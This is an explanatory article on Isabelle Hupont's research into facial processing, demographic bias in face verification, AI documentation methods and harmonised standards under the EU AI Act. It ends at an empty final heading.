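# Isabelle Hupont's research on documenting AI systems, standards and facial processing under the EU AI Act

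## Isabelle Hupont's career and the parts of the AI Act her work concerns

Isabelle Hupont Torres is a telecommunication engineer and computer scientist who spent most of her career building software that analyzes faces. From 2021 to 2025 she worked at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. Her research there included how developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should document their systems under the AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk of their use. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024.

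Hupont built facial processing systems for a robotics laboratory and a security company before she began to advise on rules for them. Her move from faces to legal documentation follows from the scope of the AI Act, which singles out face recognition and emotion recognition in its bans, its list of high-risk uses and its transparency rules. How the Act treats a system usually depends on the system's intended use, which a developer's notes on code and training data may leave out.

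### From emotion recognition to policy

Hupont received her engineering degree from the University of Zaragoza in 2006 and her doctorate in 2010. The doctorate was in AI according to *Isabelle Hupont Torres*, a profile by the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), but in computer science engineering according to her own CV, which describes a thesis on sensing emotion in faces and combining several kinds of signal. From 2007 to 2015 she managed research projects at the Aragon Institute of Technology on subjects including smart homes and interactive television. She then spent two years in Paris, at a robotics institute of the CNRS and Sorbonne University, writing software that let social robots recognise facial expressions in real time.

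In 2017 she became chief research officer of Herta Security, a face recognition company in Barcelona. She worked there on large-scale face recognition, crowd behaviour analysis and DemogPairs, a test of demographic bias in face recognition. She joined the JRC in Seville in 2021 and worked on its HUMAINT project, which studies how AI affects human behaviour.

Her early research addressed a weakness in the usual method of reading emotion from faces, which sorts each face into one of a few basic emotions such as happiness, anger or fear. These categories don't fit a face that mixes surprise and pleasure well, and they group mild annoyance with rage. *Sensing facial emotions in a continuous 2D affective space* (2010) describes a system that instead represents each face as a point on a plane. One axis, evaluation, runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and the other, activation, runs from calm to excited.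 The point can fall between named emotions when a face shows a blend, and its position also indicates the emotion's intensity.

The system still depends on the named emotions because it first combines several classifiers to assign the face to discrete categories, then converts the result into coordinates. A mistake at the first stage can therefore carry over into the second. A follow-up, *Recognizing Emotions from Video in a Continuous 2D Space*, applied the method to each frame of a video and added a Kalman filter, a standard technique that predicts where a moving point will go next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter keeps the estimate steady when a hand covers the face or the tracking slips. Both systems read expressions, but whether an expression reliably shows what a person feels is disputed, and the AI Act's recitals express serious concern about it.

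### Who does the research on emotion

At the JRC, Hupont studied the research community in her old field, affective computing, the branch of AI that recognises, processes or imitates emotion. *Measuring and Fostering Diversity in Affective Computing Research* (Hupont, Tolan and colleagues, 2024) covers 2011 to 2021 and draws on the field's main journal, its main conference and the executive committee of its association. The journal and conference supplied 1,175 papers. Software inferred each author's gender from their name, as man or woman only, and the team corrected labels by hand. They also had to review or fill in about 67% of the affiliation types manually.

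For gender and type of institution, they used plain percentages. The number of countries and topics varies from year to year, so they used several indexes for those. The Shannon index, borrowed from ecology, is H′ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of authors from country i. It rises as the shares become more even. It doesn't account for distance, so a conference split equally between France and Spain scores the same as one split equally between France and Japan. The Rao-Stirling index, Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, therefore weights each pair of countries by dᵢⱼ, the distance between their capitals, scaled to the largest distance in that year's group.

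Women made up between 21% and 34% of the journal's authors in any year, and between 12% and 29% of the association's committee. At the conference, their share rose from 29% in 2011 to 44% in 2021. Hupont and colleagues write that the share stays well below 40% in all three sources, which is true of the averages but not of the 2021 conference, an online edition with half as many authors as the one before. They also found more women among first authors, who tend to be junior, than among last authors, who tend to be senior. They read this as a "leaky pipeline", in which women leave the field as careers advance, but a snapshot of author order would look the same if a younger generation of women had not yet reached seniority. Academic institutions supplied 79% to 90% of contributors to the journal and the conference. Almost no authors came from Africa or Latin America.

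The study's figures on representation are much firmer than its evidence for its boldest claim, that the diversity of researchers influences the diversity of topics. Both kinds of diversity peaked at the conference in 2015 and 2019 and dipped in 2017 and 2021, but the conference was also smaller in the years of the dips. The 2015 edition had 155 papers from 31 countries on 48 topics, while the 2021 edition had 56 papers from 21 countries on 14 topics. A larger conference will tend to have more countries and more topics, so the parallel is weak evidence of influence.

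### Her present post and the 2025 preprint

Hupont's last work at the JRC also covered virtual worlds and the use of AI in the public sector. The undated EIPA profile still lists her there, but according to her CV, since 2025 she has been a scientific adviser at Spain's Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities and a member of the minister's cabinet. Universidad de Zaragoza's exhibition catalogue *Horizontes EINA* (2025) also lists her as adviser to the minister.

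Hupont continued her research on virtual worlds in an October 2025 preprint, *Exploring the Potential of Citiverses for Regulatory Learning*. Hupont, Ponti and Schade (2025) ask whether officials could try out rules in a "citiverse", a virtual city that is updated to match a real one and where residents take part as avatars. A regulator could simulate a flood or a power grid failure there without endangering anybody. A regulatory sandbox, an existing arrangement that lets companies test products under modified rules, is more limited because it is usually local and runs at the speed of real events.

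The evidence is a survey of May 2025. The team invited 24 experts and 10 took part: three science advisers to the Spanish government, one to the British, three JRC researchers and three Commission policymakers. They rated 26 research areas from 0 to 4. Four came out on top, each with a median of 3 and a high score for agreement:

- simulating high-stakes scenarios
- the psychology of trust and engagement
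- simulation software that scales
- testing rules for emergencies

The panel ranked air quality first among 12 possible experiments. In their open answers, panel members named obstacles such as immature platforms, a lack of digital skills in public administration and, in one case, "political will".

Hupont and colleagues call these results indicative, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The experts rated their own knowledge of citiverses at 3 out of 5 or lower, and six of the ten came from the Spanish government or the JRC, Hupont's present and former employers. The measure of agreement is also flawed. It is based on Shannon entropy, which measures how ratings are spread over the categories but does not account for how far apart those categories are, so a panel split between 0 and 4 gets the same score as one split between 3 and 4. That may be why the paper describes opinion on scalable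 simulation as polarised in one place and as a strong consensus in another. The study produced a research agenda and did not test any rules in a citiverse.

### Risk levels and intended purpose

Most of the AI Act's rules apply to an AI system in a particular role, and the usual summary has four levels of risk. (General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate chapter.)

The top level covers practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build a face recognition database. High-risk systems come next, and a company may put them on the market only if they meet set requirements. The third level carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes. The Act sets no particular requirements for other systems, such as spam filters and most video games. The levels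 can overlap. For example, where the Act permits emotion recognition, it generally treats it as high-risk, and whoever uses the system must also inform the people exposed to it.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is that it is a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. The second is that it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement or migration. A system listed in Annex III is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption.

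Both ways depend on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states for the system, including its context and conditions. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The definition of intended purpose covers sales material and public statements as well as the manual and the technical file, which limits how far a provider can lower a system's risk level by describing it modestly. A customer who puts a system that is not high-risk to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

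Consider a camera that follows a driver's eyes and head. Its software estimates where the driver is looking and how often the eyelids close.

- **In a new car**, it sounds a warning when the driver looks away from the road. Here it is a safety component, and therefore high-risk. Cars are a special case, though: the Act leaves the detailed duties to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval, and obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds to those rules.
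- **In a haulage firm**, the same software scores drivers on attentiveness, and managers use the scores to decide who keeps a job. Monitoring and evaluating workers is on the Annex III list, so the system is high-risk and the Act's own duties apply in full.
- **In the same firm**, an add-on infers from drivers' faces whether they are angry or bored. The Act prohibits inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue does not count as an emotion.
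- **In a racing game**, the player's gaze turns the view on the screen. None of the special rules applies.

All four cases could involve the same camera and most of the same code, so an inspector who had only the code and a table of error rates could not tell which rules to apply.

### What a provider must do

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must examine its data for gaps and biases, build in automatic logging, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also give instructions to organisations that use the system. Before selling the system, the provider draws up technical documentation showing how it meets these requirements and puts it through a conformity assessment. In most Annex III areas, the provider may carry out this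 assessment itself. It must keep the documentation for ten years. Legislators have since postponed the date from which the high-risk duties apply.

The first item the Act requires in the technical documentation is an AI system's intended purpose. Hupont's use case cards are a template for recording that purpose.

Many of these duties go back to the seven requirements for trustworthy AI in the non-binding ethics guidelines that the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. Hupont and other researchers used these requirements as a benchmark before there was a law. The Act matches them closely but not completely.

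| Requirement of 2019 | Nearest duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design that lets people supervise and stop the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality and handling of data |
| Transparency | Instructions for use, logs, technical documentation |
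| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks of data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No dedicated requirement; voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Quality management; technical documentation |

The fairness requirement is broader than the table suggests. Hupont and colleagues note in the diversity study that it also covers accessibility and the participation of the people a system affects, and they interpret it as calling for a diverse community of developers. The Act's high-risk requirements, however, do not cover who should work in a laboratory.

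### What the JRC can and cannot decide

The European Commission describes the task of its Joint Research Centre (JRC) as research that provides independent advice to EU policymakers. The JRC has no vote on EU laws, which the Commission proposes and the Parliament and the Council amend and adopt. Hupont's CV lists scientific support for policy on the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and related standards.

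Hupont therefore interprets the AI Act as a researcher close to the European Commission, which proposed it. Publications from the Joint Research Centre (JRC) commonly carry a disclaimer; *JRC Essentials*, for example, states that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Her papers likewise give their authors' views and bind neither the Commission nor a court. She did much of her work on the Act between its proposal in 2021 and its adoption in 2024, when the definitions and the list of high-risk uses were still changing, so a system she placed at one risk level under the draft may belong at another under the law in force.

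## Facial processing: bias in face recognition and a survey of 60 applications

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A phone does this when its owner looks at the screen, and so does an airport gate that compares a traveller with a passport photo. While Hupont was at Herta Security, she and Fernández built *DemogPairs* (2019), a test of whether such software works equally well for different groups of people. It contains 10,800 facial images in six equal groups: Asian, Black and White women, and Asian, Black and White men.

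### How verification works and where it goes wrong

*Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) describes the usual procedure for comparing two face images. Software finds and aligns the face in each image. A neural network then turns each face into an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents its features. A formula calculates a similarity score from the two lists, and if the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system declares a match.

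The system can make two kinds of error: a false match, where it accepts an impostor pair (photos of two different people), and a false non-match, where it rejects a genuine pair (two photos of one person). A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. A false non-match may lock somebody out of a bank account. A false match can have worse consequences, such as the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, which Kotwal and Marcel cite.

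Many systems apply one threshold to everybody, which can lead to bias. If a network tends to give pairs of different Asian women higher scores than pairs of different White men, the same threshold will produce more false matches among Asian women, even though the average error rate may be very low.

Hupont and Fernández ran three face recognition models (SphereFace, FaceNet and ResNet50) on their images and concluded that the models suffered from "a very structured and damaging demographic bias". They also measured how unevenly the popular public face datasets represented women, men and ethnic groups, which they say nobody had quantified before.

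### Whether the test pairs are too easy

DemogPairs compares every image with every other image. Each of the 10,800 images has 10,799 possible partners, and dividing by two avoids counting a pair twice:

10,800 × 10,799 / 2 = 58,314,600

The paper's 58.3 million pairs come from images of 600 people, with an average of 18 images each. If every person has exactly 18, 91,800 of the pairs are genuine and the other 99.8% are impostor pairs.

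Most of these impostor pairs are easy to reject because they combine people from different demographic groups, such as an Asian man and a White woman. With 1,800 images in each group, there are 48.6 million such pairs, or 83% of the total. Few real impostors would try to pass for somebody who looks so different. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face recognition, used impostor pairs from the same demographic group when it compared groups in 2019.

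Popescu, Ştefan and colleagues (2021), in *Face Verification with Challenging Imposters and Diversified Demographics*, measured how much the choice of impostors affects accuracy. They did not test DemogPairs, but they tested FaceNet, one of the three models in the DemogPairs study. FaceNet's accuracy fell from 98.4% with randomly chosen impostors to 82.6% when they paired each person with the most similar face among 52,410 others. The accuracy of the best of their five models fell only from 98.8% to 95.8%.

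The easy pairs also hid differences between groups. FaceNet scored 98.4% for both women and men with random impostors, but 81.6% for women and 83.5% for men with the most similar ones. The gap between Germany and South Korea grew from less than one percentage point to more than ten. Results for India were well above those for South Korea, a difference that would be hidden if both countries were combined into a single "Asian" group.

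This criticism weakens DemogPairs more as a measure of average accuracy than as a dataset. Because the set contains every possible pair, it includes all the lookalikes among its 600 people, and a researcher can discard the pairs that cross groups. It also has enough impostor pairs to study rare errors, since a false match rate of one in 100,000 would still leave about 580 false matches. But 600 people provide few close lookalikes. When Popescu and colleagues drew the most similar impostors from 1,000 people instead of 52,410, FaceNet's accuracy was seven points higher.

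### What equal numbers leave unequal

DemogPairs has the same number of people and the same number of images in each group. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, argue that these are the wrong numbers to equalise in a verification test. They drew samples of 200, 100 and 50 people per group from a large dataset, with different numbers of images per person, and the distribution of scores barely changed.

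Other features of the images affect accuracy, including head angle, lighting and sharpness. DemogPairs does not control for these, and its makers did not clean out photos filed under the wrong name. If one group's photos are darker or more often mislabelled, a model may do worse on that group for reasons largely unrelated to how it handles the group's faces.

Wu and Bowyer built an alternative dataset that selects images for similar quality, brightness and head angle, and removes suspect identity labels. They set the match threshold by the false match rate for White men and compared the other groups' rates with that rate. The false match rate for Asian women was 53 times that for White men in an older "balanced" dataset and 16 times in the new one. For Black women, the ratio fell only from 36 to 30. Poor control of image conditions therefore accounted for much of the apparent gap for Asian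 women, but large differences remained.

The gap between demographic groups also depends on the strength of the model. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the weakest of the five systems that Wu and Bowyer tested accepted 65% of the genuine pairs of Asian women and 86% of those of White men. The strongest accepted 90% and 99%, and about 98% for both Black women and Black men.

### What causes the gaps

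The subtitle of DemogPairs refers to "the impact of demographic imbalance". Kotwal and Marcel report that training models on demographically balanced data, the obvious remedy, reduces the differences between groups to some extent but does not remove them. In one experiment they review, equal numbers of women and men in the training data did not narrow the gender gap. In another, a training set weighted towards African faces reduced racial differences more than a balanced set did.

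Appearance explains part of the remaining gender gap. Long hair can cover some of a face, and makeup can change how it looks from one photo to the next. Kotwal and Marcel describe one study in which the gap nearly vanished once the test images were matched for hairstyle, and another in which it disappeared when women and men had the same facial attributes. These findings suggest that some of the measured effect of gender comes from how women and men usually present themselves. Women whom the system fails to recognise are still disadvantaged, but the remedy may be better images rather than more photos of women.

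Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalize false match rates. It also requires the operator to know or guess each person's ethnicity and gender, which creates new errors and may conflict with data protection or anti-discrimination law.

The gaps between groups persist. NIST found in 2019 that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. False positives were most frequent among West African, East African and East Asian people. *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (2025) reports that FaceNet and a newer model, ArcFace, both performed worst on Asian faces. Kotwal and Marcel cite an evaluation of five commercial systems that compare a selfie with an identity document, in which only two gave equitable results across groups.

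How large a gap appears depends partly on the formula. NIST has used the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates. Another measure, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, uses differences:

FDR = 1 − (αA + (1 − α)B)

Here A is the largest difference in false match rates between any two groups, B is the largest difference in false non-match rates, and α sets their relative weight. A score of 1 means no difference. Suppose one group has a false match rate of 0.01% and another has 1%, with equal false non-match rates and α at 0.5. The second group's false match rate is 100 times the first's, but the FDR is 0.995, which looks almost perfect. A provider that reports only the FDR would tell a buyer very little about the risk to the second group.

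### A survey of 60 applications

DemogPairs measures how a model handles pairs of faces, regardless of what the model is used for. At the JRC, Hupont turned to studying those uses. In *The landscape of facial processing applications in the context of the European AI Act* (June 2022), Hupont, Tolan, Gunes and colleagues set out to list the main real-world applications of facial processing, their umbrella term for AI that infers something from facial images or alters them.

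They divided the field into 12 technical tasks and searched the research literature and the market. Of 37,194 papers, only 211 named a real application, or about one in 176. They also examined 183 companies. The result was a list of 60 applications:

| Type of application | Number |
|---|---|
| Identifying people | 20 |
| Sorting people into categories, such as age or gender | 7 |
| Recognising emotions | 18 |
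| Other uses | 15 |

The list records kinds of use but not how common each one is. The 18 emotion recognition applications may together have far fewer users than phone unlocking alone. Few papers name an application, so a company that builds a product from published research will seldom find in the paper the intended purpose on which most of its duties under the AI Act depend.

The survey also identified technical obstacles to trustworthy systems, including mislabelled and unbalanced data. Unbalanced data can make a useless system look accurate. On one standard test set, a gender classifier that always answers "man" scores 74% because most of the faces are men's. Averaging its scores for men (100%) and women (0%) gives 50%, the same as random guessing. Older datasets are often unbalanced. According to Popescu and colleagues, 77.5% of the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used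 test set, are of men.

### One technique at several levels of risk

Like the driver-facing camera, the same matching software can fall under a ban, the high-risk rules or neither, depending on who uses it, when and where.

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, for example to search the faces in a station live. It allows three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and searching for suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally authorise it beforehand.

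If the police run the same search on recorded footage the next day, the ban does not apply, but the system is high-risk under Annex III. A system that a private company uses to pick out known shoplifters as they enter is generally high-risk too, although data protection law may forbid it. Software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, for example to unlock a phone or open an office door, is outside the high-risk category for biometrics.

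The Act prohibits categorisation systems that use biometric data to deduce an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets. Without this exception, researchers could find it harder to sort images into groups and test for racial bias, as DemogPairs does. Systems that infer other sensitive or protected attributes are generally high-risk.

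### The 2022 ratings against the adopted law

The survey rated its applications under the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Its authors warned that the ratings could change, and the law changed most on emotion recognition. The proposal treated it as high-risk in policing and migration, and for other uses mainly required whoever used it to inform the people exposed to it. The adopted Act treats emotion recognition in general as high-risk, and Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring emotions at work and in educational institutions.

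| Use | Proposal of 2021 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a candidate's emotions in a job interview | High-risk, as recruitment | Prohibited |
| Watching students for signs of cheating in an exam | Probably high-risk, as assessment of students | High-risk; prohibited if it infers emotions |
| Detecting a driver's drowsiness in a new car | Safety component under vehicle rules | Unchanged |
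| Inferring a private driver's mood to choose music | Duty to inform | High-risk, with a duty to inform |
| Inferring a suspect's emotions in a police interrogation | High-risk | High-risk |

The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, settle some borderline cases, though they don't bind the courts. They count recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban on inferring emotions there also covers job candidates. Software that scores a candidate's answers without inferring emotions remains high-risk.

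Under the guidelines, the ban on inferring students' emotions does not cover an online exam system that tracks their eyes to detect forbidden notes. The ban does apply if the supplier adds a score for nervousness. The adopted Act also lists detecting prohibited behaviour during tests as a separate high-risk use, which removes the doubt about the proposal.

A similar distinction, between fatigue and emotion, applies to driver monitoring, so the ban does not cover drowsiness alarms, even when the driver is at work. A haulage firm would need the safety exception to detect drivers' anger, and that exception is narrow under the guidelines.

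The Act's treatment of police interrogation is harder to defend on scientific grounds. Legislators banned emotion recognition in job interviews partly because they doubted its reliability, as the recitals explain. But the ban covers only workplaces and schools, so it does not protect a suspect in a police station, where a mistaken inference could contribute to a prosecution. The duty to inform people also has an exception for systems that the law permits for investigating crime.

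Two other changes affect the data used in facial processing. The proposal required the data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". No large face dataset could meet that standard. Wu and Bowyer had to adjust the age, gender or race labels of 146,842 images while preparing data from VGGFace2, a dataset of more than three million faces. That was more than a tenth of the images they had kept up to that point. Article 10 of the adopted Act requires data to be error-free "to the best extent possible" in view of the intended purpose. This is achievable, but providers and inspectors must decide how many wrong labels are acceptable.

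The other change is Article 5(1)(e), which was not in the proposal and bans untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet and security cameras. The ban most clearly applies to companies such as Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of online photos. Under the guidelines, collecting pictures of one particular person is not untargeted. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but other laws still apply to research datasets, and Popescu and colleagues note that owners had already withdrawn several after legal and ethical complaints.

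These bans have applied since February 2025, but legislators have postponed the high-risk duties. A company that relied on the 2022 ratings for a job interview product would therefore have prepared for the postponed duties and missed the ban.

### Judging whether an intervention is proportionate

Even where the Act permits police to search a crowd for a face, the search must be necessary and proportionate. The Act does not provide a method for deciding this, but Negri, Hupont and Gómez proposed one in *A Framework for Assessing Proportionate Intervention with Face Recognition Systems in Real-Life Scenarios* (2024).

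Their framework places each planned use on a graph with two axes, ethical cost and security gain. Ethical cost depends on factors such as the number of people in the scene and the consequences for their rights and freedoms. Security gain depends on factors such as the harm the wanted person could do. Searching a small crowd for an armed attacker would compare favourably with searching a full stadium for a pickpocket. Negri and colleagues applied the framework to scenarios inspired by real deployments.

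The number of false alarms depends on the size of the crowd as well as the error rate. If police compare 50,000 spectators with a photo of one suspect, a false match rate of one in 10,000 will produce about five false alarms. If the rate is 30 times higher for one ethnic group, most of the innocent people officers stop may come from that group, even if it is a small part of the crowd.

To use the graph, officials must state what they are weighing, which makes their decision easier to challenge. But security and privacy have no common unit, so two officials could place the same operation at different points. The scenarios show how to use the framework but do not test whether it leads to better or more consistent decisions. An operation outside the Act's three exceptions remains unlawful even if its position on the graph is favourable.

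Hupont's survey took its applications from papers and companies, so it could miss uses that nobody had yet described or sold. In *ExploreGen* (2024), Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues instead used a large language model to generate possible uses of facial recognition and analysis and assign each a risk level under the AI Act. In user studies, 25 AI practitioners judged 94.5% of the classifications accurate.

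A list of this kind is quick to produce and to redo when the law changes. However, the score measures agreement with practitioners, and no regulator or court checked the answers. Short descriptions can also mislead, as in the exam case. "Monitoring students during an online test" could refer to a high-risk system or a prohibited one, because it doesn't specify whether the software infers emotions.

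## Documentation methods as a basis for AI Act standards

Developers had several voluntary methods for documenting data and models before the AI Act existed. *Documenting high-risk AI* (Hupont, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared such methods with the duties in the Commission's 2021 proposal and assessed whether the methods could serve as a basis for technical standards.

### Information for deployers and for inspectors

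The paper examines two of the duties on providers of high-risk systems. Article 13 requires instructions for use for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to Recital 72, these should enable deployers to understand how the system works. Article 11 requires technical documentation for public authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain systems before sale. Annex IV lists the minimum contents of this documentation.

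| Subject | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Technical documentation (Annex IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose | Intended purpose, versions, links to other hardware and software |
| Data | What input the system needs | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data |
| Performance | Accuracy and its limits, including for particular groups where appropriate | Test methods, signed and dated test reports, reasons for the choice of metrics |
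| Design | How to interpret the output; hardware needed | Architecture, main design choices, computing resources |
| Oversight | Measures that help people supervise the system | An assessment of those measures |
| Risk | Foreseeable circumstances that could cause harm | The risk management system and the plan for monitoring after sale |
| Standards | No entry | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead |

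Legislators added several items to Article 13 after the proposal, including the hardware a deployer needs and how to collect and interpret the system's logs. A method that satisfied the proposal in 2023 may therefore not meet the adopted law's requirements.

### Six methods against 20 items

Hupont and colleagues identified 20 items of information that the documentation of an AI system and its datasets needs. They then examined six widely used methods. Three describe datasets:

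- **Datasheets for Datasets**, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a questionnaire about why and how somebody collected the data.
- **The Dataset Nutrition Label** presents key facts in modules that software can partly fill in.
- **Accountability for Machine Learning** borrows from software engineering and records the decisions behind a dataset at each stage of its life.

The other three methods cover more than the data. Model Cards, from researchers at Google, summarise a trained model in a page or two. IBM based its AI FactSheets on the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue in other industries. The framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classifies a system by its context, data, model and task.

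*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) reports that FactSheets had the highest overall coverage, followed by Model Cards and the OECD framework. The three dataset methods covered data well but not the technical information about the AI system. FactSheets' lead is unsurprising, since a FactSheet is a supplier's declaration, which serves much the same purpose as technical documentation.

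Point 2(d) of Annex IV shows how two of the methods differ. A provider that has trained a system to read emotions from photographs of faces, for example, must describe the training images "in terms of datasheets". The description must cover where the images came from, their main characteristics, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them.

A datasheet covers nearly all of this. It includes questions about who created the dataset and why, how they collected the images, which age or gender groups the dataset identifies and in what proportions, and who labelled it. But each datasheet describes only one dataset, so a provider that combined three datasets would need three datasheets and an account of how it merged the data.

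A model card has a heading for training data, but its inventors accept that a company may be unable to disclose much. They then ask only for minimal information, such as how the data are distributed across groups, which would not satisfy point 2(d). The card is stronger on point 3 of Annex IV, which requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. A provider that used both methods would still have to describe separately what staff see on the screen and how they can overrule the system.

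A method's coverage score also depends on how finely the law is divided into items. Golpayegani and colleagues had earlier found 50 items in Annex IV, compared with 20 in Hupont's list. A method can cover a broad item such as "training data" but miss half of the narrower items within it. The law's wording adds to the difficulty. *Une analyse critique des exigences en matière de documentation technique* (2025) identifies several inconsistencies and ambiguities in Article 11 and Annex IV.

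### A wider search

*The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches* (Micheli, Hupont and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison later that year. It started from six influential papers and collected 2,237 works that cited them or were cited by them. Screening left 36 documentation methods, of which 18 cover only data, four cover only models, and 14 cover both.

The team labelled the last group "AI system", which overstates its scope. A system also has an interface, hardware and people who supervise it, and Micheli and colleagues conclude that most methods neglect these. They found that 32 of the 36 methods address developers, 15 address auditors and 12 address authorities. None focused explicitly on compliance with the law, which is understandable because the search ended in October 2022, when the Act was still a draft.

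They nevertheless write that the methods suited to auditors and authorities "have the potential to evolve into standards". The evidence supports this for data and models, where a standard could adopt existing questions. Standard-writers would have much less to draw on for oversight, architecture and the setting in which a system operates. The study also compares only the information the templates cover, and does not test whether an inspector could reach a correct decision from a completed one.

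### How a harmonised standard is made

A documentation method gains legal weight only if it becomes part of a harmonised standard, which takes five steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. For the AI Act, it did so in May 2023.
2. CEN and CENELEC, two of those organisations, draft the text. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has worked since June 2021. National standards bodies send experts, collect public comments and vote.
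3. The Commission assesses whether the result meets its request and the law.
4. If so, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Providers that follow the standard then enjoy a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

The presumption means that an authority must treat a provider that follows the standard as compliant unless it has evidence to the contrary. Providers may ignore the standard but must then demonstrate compliance another way.

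Standards matter more for biometric systems, including emotion recognition, because under Article 43 their providers may carry out the conformity assessment themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise they need a notified body.

The process left little room for the 2023 paper's proposal. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the Commission's draft request did not call for standards on documenting data, models or AI systems, and that the standards organisations' work plan included none specifically on these subjects. The Commission's list did include information for deployers, so methods such as Model Cards could still influence the standards for Article 13, but no standard was planned for Article 11.

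### The JRC's review of existing standards

The JRC advised the standard-writers on which existing documents they could reuse. Its main report from this period was *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (2023), by Soler Garrido, Tolan, Hupont and seven others. An earlier JRC survey covered about 140 documents from several organisations. The update examines eight from the IEEE, an international engineering association: five standards and three sets of certification criteria.

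Two experts independently reviewed each document using the same questionnaire, then met to agree on a verdict. They rated general qualities such as maturity and level of detail as a strong match, a partial match or a potential misalignment with the Act. They also scored the document's coverage of each relevant article of the proposal from 0 to 1, roughly breadth multiplied by depth. A standard that covers half of an article in half the necessary detail would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as would one that covers a quarter of the article in full detail. The score alone is a poor guide to what is reusable, because a drafter could copy the second standard almost unchanged but would have to rework the first.

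The written verdicts are more useful:

- **IEEE P7003**, on bias, was a relevant source, and further advanced than the equivalent from ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies.
- **IEEE P7001**, on transparency, had useful material on human oversight and on logging a system's decisions. Its highest levels demanded explanations that might require experimental methods.
- **IEEE 7000**, on ethics in system design, offered a traceable process for turning values into product requirements. It mainly covered the early stages of a system's life, whereas the Act requires risk management throughout.

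IEEE 7000 also lets each company choose its own ethical values. Soler Garrido and colleagues point out that a company could follow the standard correctly without addressing the risks to fundamental rights covered by the Act.

The reviewers had all co-written the report, and many of the documents were unpublished drafts that the IEEE had supplied, so outsiders could not easily repeat the exercise. The report presents its scores as indicative only.

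Hupont's colleagues at the JRC have also written about standards without her. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) reviews the standards that CEN and CENELEC intended to write. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido, De Nigris and colleagues, 2024) sets out the characteristics that the finished standards should have.

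### Late standards and postponed duties

In May 2024, Hilding and Fischer's *European AI standardization and the AI Act* still gave early 2025 as the date for the standards. The first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so only in October 2025. In January 2026, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald's *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* reported that the standards were still incomplete and that providers could not yet benefit from a presumption of conformity.

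The Commission sent the request while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, which probably contributed to the delay. The Commission had also expected to rely heavily on ISO and IEC. But JRC researchers found that the main ISO/IEC standards on AI management and AI risk did not meet the Act's requirements for risk management. The risk standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, without relating it to harm to individuals. Because of these gaps, JTC 21 had to write more itself.

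The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III. Legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the expected new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It says the delay is meant to allow more time for standards, tools and guidelines.

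The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations for use until the standards are ready. It is not binding, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

### Self-certifying an emotion recognition system

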